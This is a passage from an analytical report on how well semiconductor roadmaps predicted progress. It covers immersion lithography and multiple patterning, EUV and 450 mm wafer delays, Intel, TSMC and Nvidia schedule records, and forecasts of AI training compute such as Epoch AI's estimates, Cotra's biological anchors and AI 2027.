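Immersion lithography, which the industry used in place of EUV, was not among the options in the 2001 chart. It puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer so that the lens can focus light from a wider angle, which raises the aperture from below 1 to as much as 1.35, according to the ITRS's *Lithography* (2007). In 2003 the roadmap group thought that immersion might extend 193 nm light to a half-pitch of 45 nm. By 2005 the group had dropped 157 nm light, and the first immersion machine fit for production shipped in early 2006, according to the book chapter *32 nm*. The industry then crossed the 45 nm threshold "without fanfare", according to Optics & Photonics News' *A roadmap for optical lithography*.

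With an aperture of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.28, the formula gives 40 nm, which is where single exposures reached their practical limit. But the formula limits only the spacing of lines in one exposure. Chip makers can print a finer pattern in several steps, and they use two main methods:

- They divide the lines between two masks, so that each mask carries every other line at twice the spacing. The machine prints the two sets one after the other.
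- They print one set of lines and coat the sides of each line with a thin film. Removing the original lines leaves two narrow walls in place of each one. Further masks then cut the walls to length.

The 2015 ITRS group put the limit at about 20 nm for doubling the lines this way once and 10 nm for doing it twice. The small holes that connect one layer to the next are harder to pack closely, because two exposures shrink their spacing by only about 30% and four by about 50%. Holes were therefore among the first patterns chip makers made with EUV.

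Multiple exposure kept density rising, but it was expensive. The 2009 ITRS group estimated that printing a layer with two exposures costs about twice as much as printing it with one. A new generation puts about twice as many transistors on the same area, so the lithography cost per transistor doesn't fall for a layer that goes from one exposure to two. Only the finest layers need multiple exposure, but their number grew.

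Samsung's foundry business told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip design needed 40 masks at 45/40 nm and 60 at 14 and 10 nm. It expected 80–85 at 7 nm without EUV. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, expected EUV to cut this to the 50s or 60s. Each mask layer takes 1–1.5 days to process, so a 7 nm wafer made without EUV would spend almost five months in the factory. Samsung had committed to EUV and ASML was selling it, so both had reason to make the alternative look bad, but the rise from 40 to 60 masks had already happened.

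EUV was delayed partly because its substitute, multiple immersion exposures, worked well. An Intel lithography director said in 2016 that one EUV exposure had to replace at least three ordinary masks to be worth its cost. *The potential of EUV lithography* (2019) puts the expected cost of EUV at about that of three immersion exposures. A chip maker that could manage with two exposures therefore had little reason to buy an EUV machine, even a good one. The 2009 group had been more hopeful, estimating that EUV was already cheaper than double exposure at 32 nm, but its estimate was for a product with a run of only 5,000 wafers, for which mask costs matter most.

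By the time EUV arrived, manufacturers were already making 7 nm chips without it. TSMC had decided to stay with immersion for that generation because it wanted to reach 7 nm before its rivals. The finest wiring had a half-pitch of about 20 nm, less than half the smallest size the 2001 group had thought possible with ordinary light. Export controls prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying EUV machines, so they still depend on multiple exposure.

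### The 450 mm wafer

A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, the largest size in use. Many steps in a chip factory, such as cleaning or depositing a film, treat the whole wafer at once, so their cost per wafer rises much less than the area does. But a lithography machine prints one rectangle at a time, and a larger wafer has more rectangles. The 2001 ITRS group had already warned that the move to 300 mm wafers might therefore increase lithography's share of the cost.

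An invented example shows how much this matters. The 2005 ITRS group put lithography, including masks and resist, at 30–40% of manufacturing cost. Suppose the share is 35% and grows with the area, while all the other steps cost 1.4 times as much per wafer:

- The larger wafer costs 0.35 × 2.25 + 0.65 × 1.4 ≈ 1.70 times as much to process.
- Its cost per area is 1.70 / 2.25 ≈ 0.75 of the old cost, a saving of 25%.
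- If lithography's share is 50% instead, the saving falls to 19%.

If multiple exposure raised lithography's share of the cost, the delay to EUV also weakened the case for larger wafers.

The roadmap dates for 450 mm wafers changed less than those for EUV, but none was met. The 2001 tables gave 2013 as the first year for 450 mm wafers, and the 2003 tables gave 2012. In 2005 Intel expected to use them for its 22 nm generation, which it introduced in 2012 on 300 mm wafers. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they would work with suppliers towards a pilot line in 2012. According to *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010), the 2009 roadmap committee adopted that date and added full production in 2014–2016.

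The main obstacle to 450 mm wafers was probably the question of who would pay. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine in a chip factory, while the savings would have gone first to the few chip makers large enough to fill such a factory. Only three had signed up. The equipment makers might have lost sales, since about 44,000 of the larger wafers have the same area as 100,000 wafers of 300 mm. They were being asked to develop EUV at the same time. The 2009 ITRS group listed 450 mm equipment as a cost problem, alongside the shortage of resources for developing several technologies at once. ASML paused its work on 450 mm machines in 2013.

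### Where the industry found no substitute

The 2001 committee's half-pitch forecast for 2016 was off by only about two years, even though the EUV machine that was supposed to make it possible was still three years away. The forecast came this close because it did not depend on any one machine. Flash memory makers even avoided the need for finer lines by stacking their cells.

The committee could not have identified the substitute in advance from its own list. Apart from EUV, none of the successors to optical lithography on the 2001 chart, which included electron beams, ion beams and X-rays, had reached mass production by 2020. Asking what exactly the limit applied to would have been more useful. The resolution formula limits a single exposure, and no law of physics prevents a second one. It was harder to tell whether a second exposure was affordable, and even in 2005 the roadmap group made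 its support conditional on cost.

The substitute also made each wafer more expensive because it needed extra exposures, so the delay to EUV mattered for forecasts of cost but not of density. The 450 mm wafer was supposed to offset rising costs of this kind, and nothing else lowered the cost of processing silicon by a similar amount. This is partly why Intel's processing cost per area rose 2.5-fold between its 130 nm and 14 nm generations.

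Clock speed is the clearest case where the industry had no substitute. New machines could not make up for a supply voltage that had stopped falling, and extra cores did not speed up programs that have to run one step after another.

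## Company roadmaps since the industry roadmap ended

The ITRS ended in 2016, and when EUV machines entered production in 2019, the chip makers that bought them no longer published a joint plan. Anyone forecasting chips a few years ahead had to rely mostly on individual companies' announcements. The plans that matter most for computing power are Intel's and TSMC's for manufacturing processes and Nvidia's for AI chips.

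### Why the joint roadmap lost its hold

A joint roadmap works best when many companies face the same problems and can discuss them without helping a rival. In the early 2000s, about 25 companies could make logic chips at 130 nm. After GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left at the leading edge. Memory had consolidated earlier, and by 2011, according to Flamm, three companies sold 80–90% of the world's DRAM.

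Kahng, a member of the roadmap's design group, wrote in 2013 that leading companies were increasingly choosing to "opt out" of the roadmap, partly because they were unwilling to share data that might help competitors. The volunteers then had to guess what these companies already knew. Kahng's students designed sets of standard circuit blocks to predict ones that chip makers had already developed, and students at Purdue University modelled transistors that already existed. He warned of a "vicious cycle" in which a roadmap with fewer participants becomes less useful and so loses more of them. The work was also getting harder because the roadmap covered more and more subjects, while its resources had not recovered from the 2008–2009 recession.

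Intel and others reportedly left the industry roadmap around 2012. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and to put €1.38 billion into its research on EUV and 450 mm machines. A chip maker that funds its supplier directly can influence the supplier's schedule without publishing its own.

The IRDS continues the joint work on a smaller scale. IEEE runs it with partners in Europe and Japan, and the volunteers come from universities, research institutes, suppliers and some chip companies. IEEE still lists chapters on subjects such as logic and memory, measurement, yield and the technologies that might replace today's transistors, and it added one on computing for autonomous machines in 2022. The chapters are useful for identifying unsolved problems. But the IRDS does not set the pace of the industry as the 1990s roadmaps may have done, and its 2020 schedule for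 gate pitch was about six years ahead of what imec now expects.

### Intel's 10 nm process

For a long time, Intel's record looked better than any committee's. In Flamm's list of first shipments, Intel has a new process in every even year from 2002 to 2014. From 2007 the company marketed this pattern as "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing process one year and a new processor design on the same process the next.

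The 14 nm process already came a year later than planned, in 2014. The 10 nm process then slipped repeatedly:

| When | Date Intel gave for 10 nm | Years before actual volume shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2015 | 4 |
| 2014 | 2016 (two years after 14 nm) | 3 |
| July 2015 | second half of 2017 | 2 |
| Early 2018 | second half of 2018 | 1 |
| April 2018 | 2019 | 0 |

In 2018 Intel sold small numbers of one 10 nm laptop chip with its graphics unit switched off. Laptops with 10 nm processors reached shops in volume in September 2019. Between 2012 and 2018, the promised date slipped by about eight months a year, so each new date looked plausible but got only about four months closer with each year that passed.

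The main problem was that too many chips came out defective. Intel wanted to fit 100.8 million transistors on a square millimetre, up from 37.5 million at 14 nm, without using EUV. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in April 2018 that some features needed as many as five or six patterning steps. Each extra step can introduce more defects. Hypothetically, if each step spoiled 1% of chips, ten layers with one step each would leave about 90% of them working, while ten layers with five steps each would leave about 61%. Intel also introduced cobalt wiring in the finest layers and moved the electrical contacts on top of the active part of the gate, so it had to get several new techniques right at the same time.

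Intel chose the size of the step to stay on trend, arguing that denser generations made up for the longer time between them. A 2.7-fold increase over the three years from 2014 to 2017 would have doubled density every 2.1 years, almost exactly the old pace. The increase took five years, so density doubled every 3.5 years. The ITRS design group had made a similar choice in 2013, when it picked an improvement in layout that would restore the historical rate. Both Intel and the ITRS group set their targets to match the trend, and engineers then had to find a way to meet them.

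When a process is late, a forecast that assumed it would be on time is wrong by a whole generation. A forecast based on the 2015 promise would have overestimated the density of Intel's newest chips in 2018 by a factor of 2.7. The delay affected the world's best chips much less, because TSMC's 7 nm process entered production that year with about 91 million transistors per mm².

Intel's next process, which it first called 7 nm and later Intel 4, also ran late. In July 2020 the company said that the share of working chips was about a year behind its target. A year later, under a new chief executive, Intel promised five processes in four years:

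| Process | Plan in July 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 (an improved 10 nm) | products in 2021 | on sale in November 2021 |
| Intel 4 | products in 2023 | on sale in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | production in the second half of 2023 | server chips in June 2024 |
| Intel 20A | production in 2024 | Intel cancelled it in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | early 2025 | products in late 2025 |

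This record is much better than the 10 nm one. But in 2022 Intel moved 18A up to the second half of 2024, and the process arrived in the year first planned. Intel also had TSMC make the main part of the desktop processors it had intended to make on 20A.

### TSMC's dates and density gains

TSMC has kept almost all of its dates. The table gives the density gain over the previous generation, both on paper and in Apple's first phone chip on each process. The figures for 7 nm and 5 nm come from a table that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used to argue that chip progress is slowing:

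| Process | Planned start of production | Actual start | First products on sale | Planned density gain | Gain in Apple's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | first half of 2018 (said in 2016) | second quarter of 2018 | September 2018 | 74% | 69% |
| 5 nm | first half of 2020 (said in 2016) | second quarter of 2020 | October 2020 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 nm | second half of 2022 (said in 2020) | December 2022 | September 2023 | 70% (logic only) | 36% |
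| 2 nm | 2025 (said in 2022) | fourth quarter of 2025 | after mid-2026 | over 10%, later 15% | – |

The 5 nm date is the most impressive, since TSMC gave it four years ahead and met it to within the half-year. TSMC met its 3 nm date only in a technical sense. It announced the start of volume production on 29 December 2022, two days before the end of its window, and had hardly any revenue from the process until the third quarter of 2023. "Volume production" is the company's own term, and the wait between that announcement and the first product going on sale has grown from about five months at 7 nm to nine at 3 nm and more than six at 2 nm.

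TSMC's planned density gains were less reliable than its dates, because its headline figures mostly describe logic, while phone chips also have memory and analogue circuits that shrink less. Apple's first 7 nm chip reached 91% of the process's theoretical density, but its first 5 nm chip reached only 78%. Apple's first 3 nm chip, the A17 Pro, has 19 billion transistors on about 104 mm², or 183 million per mm². Density grew 2.2-fold from the first 7 nm phone chip in 2018 to the A17 Pro in 2023, which is a doubling every 4.4 years.

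TSMC's record is good partly because its promises were modest. It planned two years between 7 nm and 5 nm but about two and a half to three years for each of the next two steps, and it promised only a small gain in density at 2 nm. A forecaster who copied TSMC's dates but assumed that every new process doubles density would have badly overestimated density. In 2024, TSMC announced the next process, A16, for production in the second half of 2026.

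### Nvidia's yearly AI chips

Nvidia designs chips and has TSMC make them. In June 2024 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised a new AI chip every year, with a new design one year and an improved version the next. AMD and Huawei publish similar plans.

| Chip | Promise | Volume shipments | Changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | shipments growing in August–October 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | Nvidia changed a mask after too few chips worked |
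| Blackwell Ultra | second half of 2025 | mid-2025 | no major ones |
| Rubin | 2026, later narrowed to the second half | August 2026 | lower memory and link speeds |
| Rubin Ultra | second half of 2027 | – | reported delay to the new rack |

Blackwell was about one quarter late, but the delay did not cost Nvidia much. In August 2024 the company forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion that quarter.

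Rubin is the best test so far, because Nvidia announced it more than two years before it shipped. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) dates the first announcement to the Computex trade fair of 2024 and the start of volume shipments to August 2026. In between, Nvidia's schedule became more precise and did not slip. In late 2025 Huang expected mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it sold that much.

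The specifications changed more than the dates. A PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, here counted in Nvidia's own 4-bit number format:

| Rubin, per chip | March 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for running models (PFLOPS) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 13 | 22 | 19.2 |
| Link to other chips (terabytes per second) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Nvidia made the last change quietly, by editing its published specifications, according to Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). The server with eight Rubin chips lost more than the rack with 72. The server's total memory bandwidth fell by 26%, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, and its memory capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes.

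Peak speed held steady because it depends on the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, which designers control. Bandwidth also depends on memory supplied by other companies. An AI chip often has to wait for data, so two chips with the same peak speed can do very different amounts of useful work. The gain customers see can also exceed the gain in peak speed. Rubin's peak speed for running models is five times Blackwell's, but NVIDIA reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, measured ten times as much text output per megawatt on one model.

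The next steps are less certain. According to VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin*, Nvidia plans to ship Rubin Ultra, which has four pieces of silicon in each package, in the second half of 2027 in a new rack called Kyber. A new design called Feynman is due in 2028. In July 2026 press reports claimed that Kyber would slip from 2027 to 2028. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied this and that suppliers in Taiwan thought the chip plans would not change either way. A week later Nvidia insisted that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rack, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). If the chip arrives on time in an older rack, Nvidia could fairly count the promise as kept, but a customer who had planned a data centre around Kyber would not.

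Product labels can mislead, as process names did. In March 2025 Nvidia used "NVL144" for a rack with 72 Rubin packages, because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. It now calls that rack NVL72 and uses "NVL144" for a Kyber rack with 144 packages. Anyone who assumes the two uses of "NVL144" mean the same thing will be off by a factor of two in the number of packages.

### Are chip plans ever beaten?

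In an essay for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, among other things, that computing won't get cheap enough by 2043 for AI to do most human work at human cost. They treat chip makers' forecasts as best cases, writing that "plans are never unexpectedly beaten" but can slip by quarters or years, as Intel's 10 nm process did.

The company record supports them on dates. None of the processes and chips above came out before the year its maker first promised, and several came out later or not at all. But the claim is too strong for specifications and sales. TSMC's density gain at 2 nm went from "over 10%" to 15%, Blackwell sold better than forecast, and Rubin's final memory bandwidth is almost 1.5 times the March 2025 figure, even after the cut. These gains rarely look like surprises because a company that gets ahead of its plan announces a new one, and people then compare the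 shipped product with the latest promise instead of the first.

The claim does not fit the industry record of the late 1990s, when chip makers began to pull ahead of the dates in the 1994 roadmap. Some of the difference comes from how far ahead the dates are set. When a company names a date one or two years ahead, it has usually finished most of the design and ordered the equipment, and a wafer spends months in the factory. The product can hardly arrive much earlier, but one defect can delay it for a long time. Over 15 years, companies can start projects sooner, run more of them at once or shorten the whole cycle, as the memory and processor makers did. Nvidia has done the same, taking about three years to get from its V100 chip of 2017 to the A100 of 2020 but only 21 months from Blackwell to Rubin.

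Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasonably treated TSMC's plans up to 2025 as close to an upper limit, and those plans turned out to be nearly right. The argument doesn't carry over to the 2030s, because no company has published a plan for that decade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say they are much less sure about chip design than about manufacturing, and Nvidia's largest gains have come from design.

### Short promises and 15-year forecasts

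A company's roadmap is a sales document. Customers use it to decide whether to buy now, wait, or order from a rival. The company therefore has a reason to announce early dates, but also to meet them, because customers build data centres to fit the planned products. Nvidia had commitments of $540 billion to suppliers and customers in November 2026, according to Shilov. A roadmap backed by that much money is good evidence of what will be on sale within a year or two.

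A company's roadmap is weaker evidence of exactly when a given speed will be available. If a chip is late, its predecessor remains the fastest on sale, and the forecast is too high by the full gain between the two. For training, Nvidia puts that gain at 3.5 times from Blackwell to Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. A rule that relies on a company's date should therefore still work if the forecast is off by one generation for at least a few months, or for years in a case like Intel's.

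Company roadmaps are also correlated now, so even several punctual ones are not independent forecasts. When Intel fell behind, TSMC's progress kept the industry's best density close to trend. But Nvidia, AMD and Apple all depend on TSMC for their leading chips, and TSMC depends on ASML for its EUV machines, so a serious problem at TSMC or ASML would delay most of the world's AI chips at once.

A 15-year industry consensus cannot give a product's release date, but it sets out the assumptions behind a growth rate and lists the problems that someone has to solve to keep it up. A company roadmap gives no such basis for a long forecast. Repeating the 3.5-fold gain from Blackwell to Rubin every two years would make AI chips about 6,400 times faster after 14 years. At the pace of Apple's phone chips, transistor density would grow only ninefold in that time. Kahng had this kind of extrapolation in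 mind when he warned of "absurd projections at the 15-year horizon".

The IRDS and imec still publish roadmaps that reach into the 2030s, but these probably shouldn't inherit the ITRS's reputation for accuracy. Most of the companies that helped write the ITRS and planned around it now keep their long-range plans private.

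## Forecasts of AI computing power

Chip makers publish plans for only a few years ahead, so anyone who forecasts AI into the 2030s has to project hardware progress from past growth. Most of these forecasts estimate training compute, because developers have improved their models largely by using more of it. They use one of two versions of the same identity:

training compute = spending × price-performance

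training compute = chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost $26,000 each, and achieves a third of the peak:

- The run uses 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds × ⅓ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
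- The chips cost $2.6 billion. If they last three years, 100 days of use costs about $240 million.
- The price-performance is therefore 2.9 × 10²⁶ / $240 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

A real run would get less computing power per dollar, because the example leaves out servers, networks, buildings and electricity. The factors are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If the true value of each of three factors is 1.5 times the forecast, the true total is about 3.4 times the forecast.

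### More chips or better chips?

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated how fast each factor has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The shares below compare logarithms, because the factors multiply:

| | Growth per year | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 33% |

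Better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, below the direct estimate of 4.2, because Epoch lacks some figures for some models.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a similar split. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

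Sales of AI chips to all buyers give a less stable answer. Epoch AI has published quarterly estimates of spending and of the performance each dollar bought. Added up by year, in 2025 dollars, they give these changes:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

Spending on chips tripled in 2024, but the chips were only slightly better value, so better hardware accounted for about 15% of that year's growth in computing power. In 2025 Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and hardware's share rose to 57%. Because chip generations last about two years, a single year is too short to separate the effects of better hardware and higher spending.

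### How fast AI chips are improving

Epoch's newest estimate is that price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, it divides the computing power of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025.

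The 49% growth estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because nearly all of the gain came late: price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The data cover little more than one change of chip generation.

Prices are another source of uncertainty. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the sale price, which includes a large profit. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra appears to offer only 2.3 times as much.

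Earlier estimates of price-performance cover longer periods and give lower rates:

| Chips covered | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics chips, 2006–2021 | 32% | 2.5 |
| The fastest of these at any time | 26% | 2.95 |
| Those that AI researchers typically used | 40% | 2.07 |
| Leading AI chips, in Epoch's hardware database | 30% | 2.6 |
| All AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |

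The first three rows come from Epoch AI's study of graphics chips, and the fourth from Epoch AI's announcement of its database. Over ten years, price-performance improves 10-fold at the slowest rate and 54-fold at the fastest. All five rates are reasonable estimates of how fast it improves.

The number format can matter as much as the choice of chips. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, and shorter numbers need smaller arithmetic units and less data traffic. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre chips have also had tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI lists peak speeds in each format, shown here in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOP/s):

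| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.09 | 28% |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 55% |

The same four chips improved 5.6-fold or 21-fold, depending on the number format. Comparing the V100's 32-bit speed with Blackwell's 8-bit speed (5 PFLOPS) gives a misleading factor of about 310. According to Epoch, lower-precision formats and tensor cores account for about half of the total improvement since those formats appeared. Epoch's headline example is that the H100 is 59 times faster in 8-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic, but the speeds Epoch lists give a factor of 30. The larger number probably uses Nvidia's advertised speed, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

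Multiplying by the number of bits, as TPP does, should remove most of this effect, but not all. Blackwell Ultra has the same 16-bit speed as Blackwell in Epoch's list, yet Epoch gives it 32% more performance per dollar. Epoch also rates it about 200 times as powerful as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, although its 16-bit speed is only 120–130 times as high. The estimate therefore seems to use Blackwell Ultra's very fast 4-bit arithmetic. Using its 16-bit speed instead lowers estimated growth between the first and last quarters from about 40% to about 31% a year.

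The lower figure is probably better for forecasts of training. Developers mostly train in 16-bit formats, and Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) suggests that they will not switch quickly. Savings from shorter number formats must also end eventually, since only 2-bit and 1-bit formats remain below 4 bits.

Chip speed and energy efficiency have improved at similar rates. Epoch AI estimates that chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that computing per watt doubles about every two years. Efficiency gains and longer training runs explain why power use has grown more slowly than compute. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, the power needed grows 4.2 / (1.53 × 1.4)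 ≈ 2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also finds that it doubles annually.

None of these figures include memory or the links between chips, which limit how fast a finished model can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Cotra's biological anchors (2020)

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the training compute needed from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then forecast how much compute a dollar would buy, how much developers would spend, and how quickly algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed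 to train an equally good model. Together, these forecasts gave the year when training would become affordable.

*Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the hardware assumptions. FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement, which at that pace takes 50 years. Cotra also sketched where a 144-fold gain over the next 20 years could come from:

- more efficient transistors: 3×
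- chips designed for AI, for example with low-precision arithmetic: 6×
- chip makers spreading their research costs over longer product lives: 2×
- lower prices as improvement slows: 2×
- larger production runs and further optimisation: 2×

The list falls a little short of the assumed rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 256 over 20 years. But its emphasis was sensible, because chip design is the largest item and only a factor of 3 depends on transistors, whose unit cost has hardly fallen since the 28 nm generation.

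Cotra's forecast growth rate of 32% a year has held up. It is below the 49% measured since 2023 and about equal to the 31% in 16-bit arithmetic. Her forecast for 2025 of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was too low. The H100 example above gives three times that, and the average dollar spent on chips in late 2025 bought almost twice as much 16-bit performance as a dollar spent on H100s. If servers, power and buildings double the cost, her forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

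The overall forecast was much further off, for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. The review uses figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 for a report card on a later version of the model.

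Algorithmic progress explains most of the gap. Cotra assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, and that difference alone gives a factor of 65 over five years. The rest came from spending, cheaper compute, and from longer training runs, which the model left out. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input and based her estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition. With the measured rates, the later version of the model puts human-level AI in 2030, while Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. The hardware forecast, which critics attacked at the time, contributed little to the error.

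### Epoch AI's physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that hardware growth will stop. It uses data on 1,948 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain nearly all of the differences in speed. The model extends both trends until transistors reach a physical minimum, which it places mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers can then add cores by using fewer transistors per core, until that also reaches a limit. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

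The predicted plateau can't be checked yet, but some chips have already passed the lower end of the forecast speed range. Biren's BR100 of 2022 has a listed speed of 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and AMD's MI300X of 2023 reaches 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's chips have stayed just below 10¹⁴ since 2022, but this is weak evidence of an early plateau because Nvidia was putting its extra transistors into tensor cores, and 16-bit speed rose 2.5-fold from the H100 to Blackwell. The model excludes tensor cores, so its forecast covers arithmetic that now matters little for AI.

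The transistor sizes are also a weak basis for a physical limit, because for recent chips the model uses node names as sizes. Epoch points out that the lengths in the names and the smallest dimension of a transistor shrank at similar rates in its data, so the dates may still be roughly right. But the length in a node name can fall to the size of an atom while every part of the chip is still larger than that.

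The study also converts its limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming that a chip lasts three years. This appears to be an error. A chip with a speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP in three years, so at $10,000 per chip the figure should be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. A forecast that used the published figure would overstate computing power per dollar by a factor of 10,000, far more than any error in the roadmaps.

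In later work on the energy chips need, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that a training run beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably require radically different hardware. If training runs grew fivefold each year from 10²⁷ FLOP, they would reach that size in about 11 years.

### AI 2027

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, looks less than three years ahead. It estimates the supply of AI chips from the bottlenecks in their production, and projects that the world's stock will grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

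Epoch's sales estimates allow a rough check of the forecast. The number of H100 equivalents sold is the dollars spent on each type of chip, multiplied by its performance relative to an H100 and divided by $26,000. Sales from 2023 to March 2025 come to 8.9 million, close to the forecast's starting point of 10 million. By the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million, measured by performance in 16-bit arithmetic, and the forecast implies 18 million. The error factor is 0.9 after nine months, although the sales figures include chips that buyers had not yet installed.

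The forecast was further off on the growth rate than on the level. It implies an 84% increase over those nine months, while sales imply 125%. Epoch AI separately estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. New capacity has since kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the stock will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027, a few months earlier than forecast.

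The error was small partly because chips for 2025 were already on order when the forecast came out. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the AI 2027 forecast to 2031 and predicts that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. The roadmaps predicted slowdowns too early several times, but a shortage of machines that one company builds is easier to foresee than a limit to shrinking transistors.

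### An error band from past technologies

All three forecasts rest on growth rates, and none of those rates is certain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to estimate the error from the past record of many technologies. Let p be the cost of a technology and y the natural logarithm of p. Each year, y changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

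yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a random walk with drift, a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. The usual method instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and assumes that cost will return to the line after a bad year. The 2013 ITRS committee took the line-fitting view when it added a factor to its density model to restore the historical rate.

Two things can make a forecast for τ years ahead wrong. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster knows the drift only from a limited number of past changes, m. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the standard error of the forecast logarithm is

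K × √(τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from uncertainty about the drift. The second grows faster, so over long periods a short data record adds more error than the shocks do. The error divided by this standard error follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose tails are wider because K is also an estimate.

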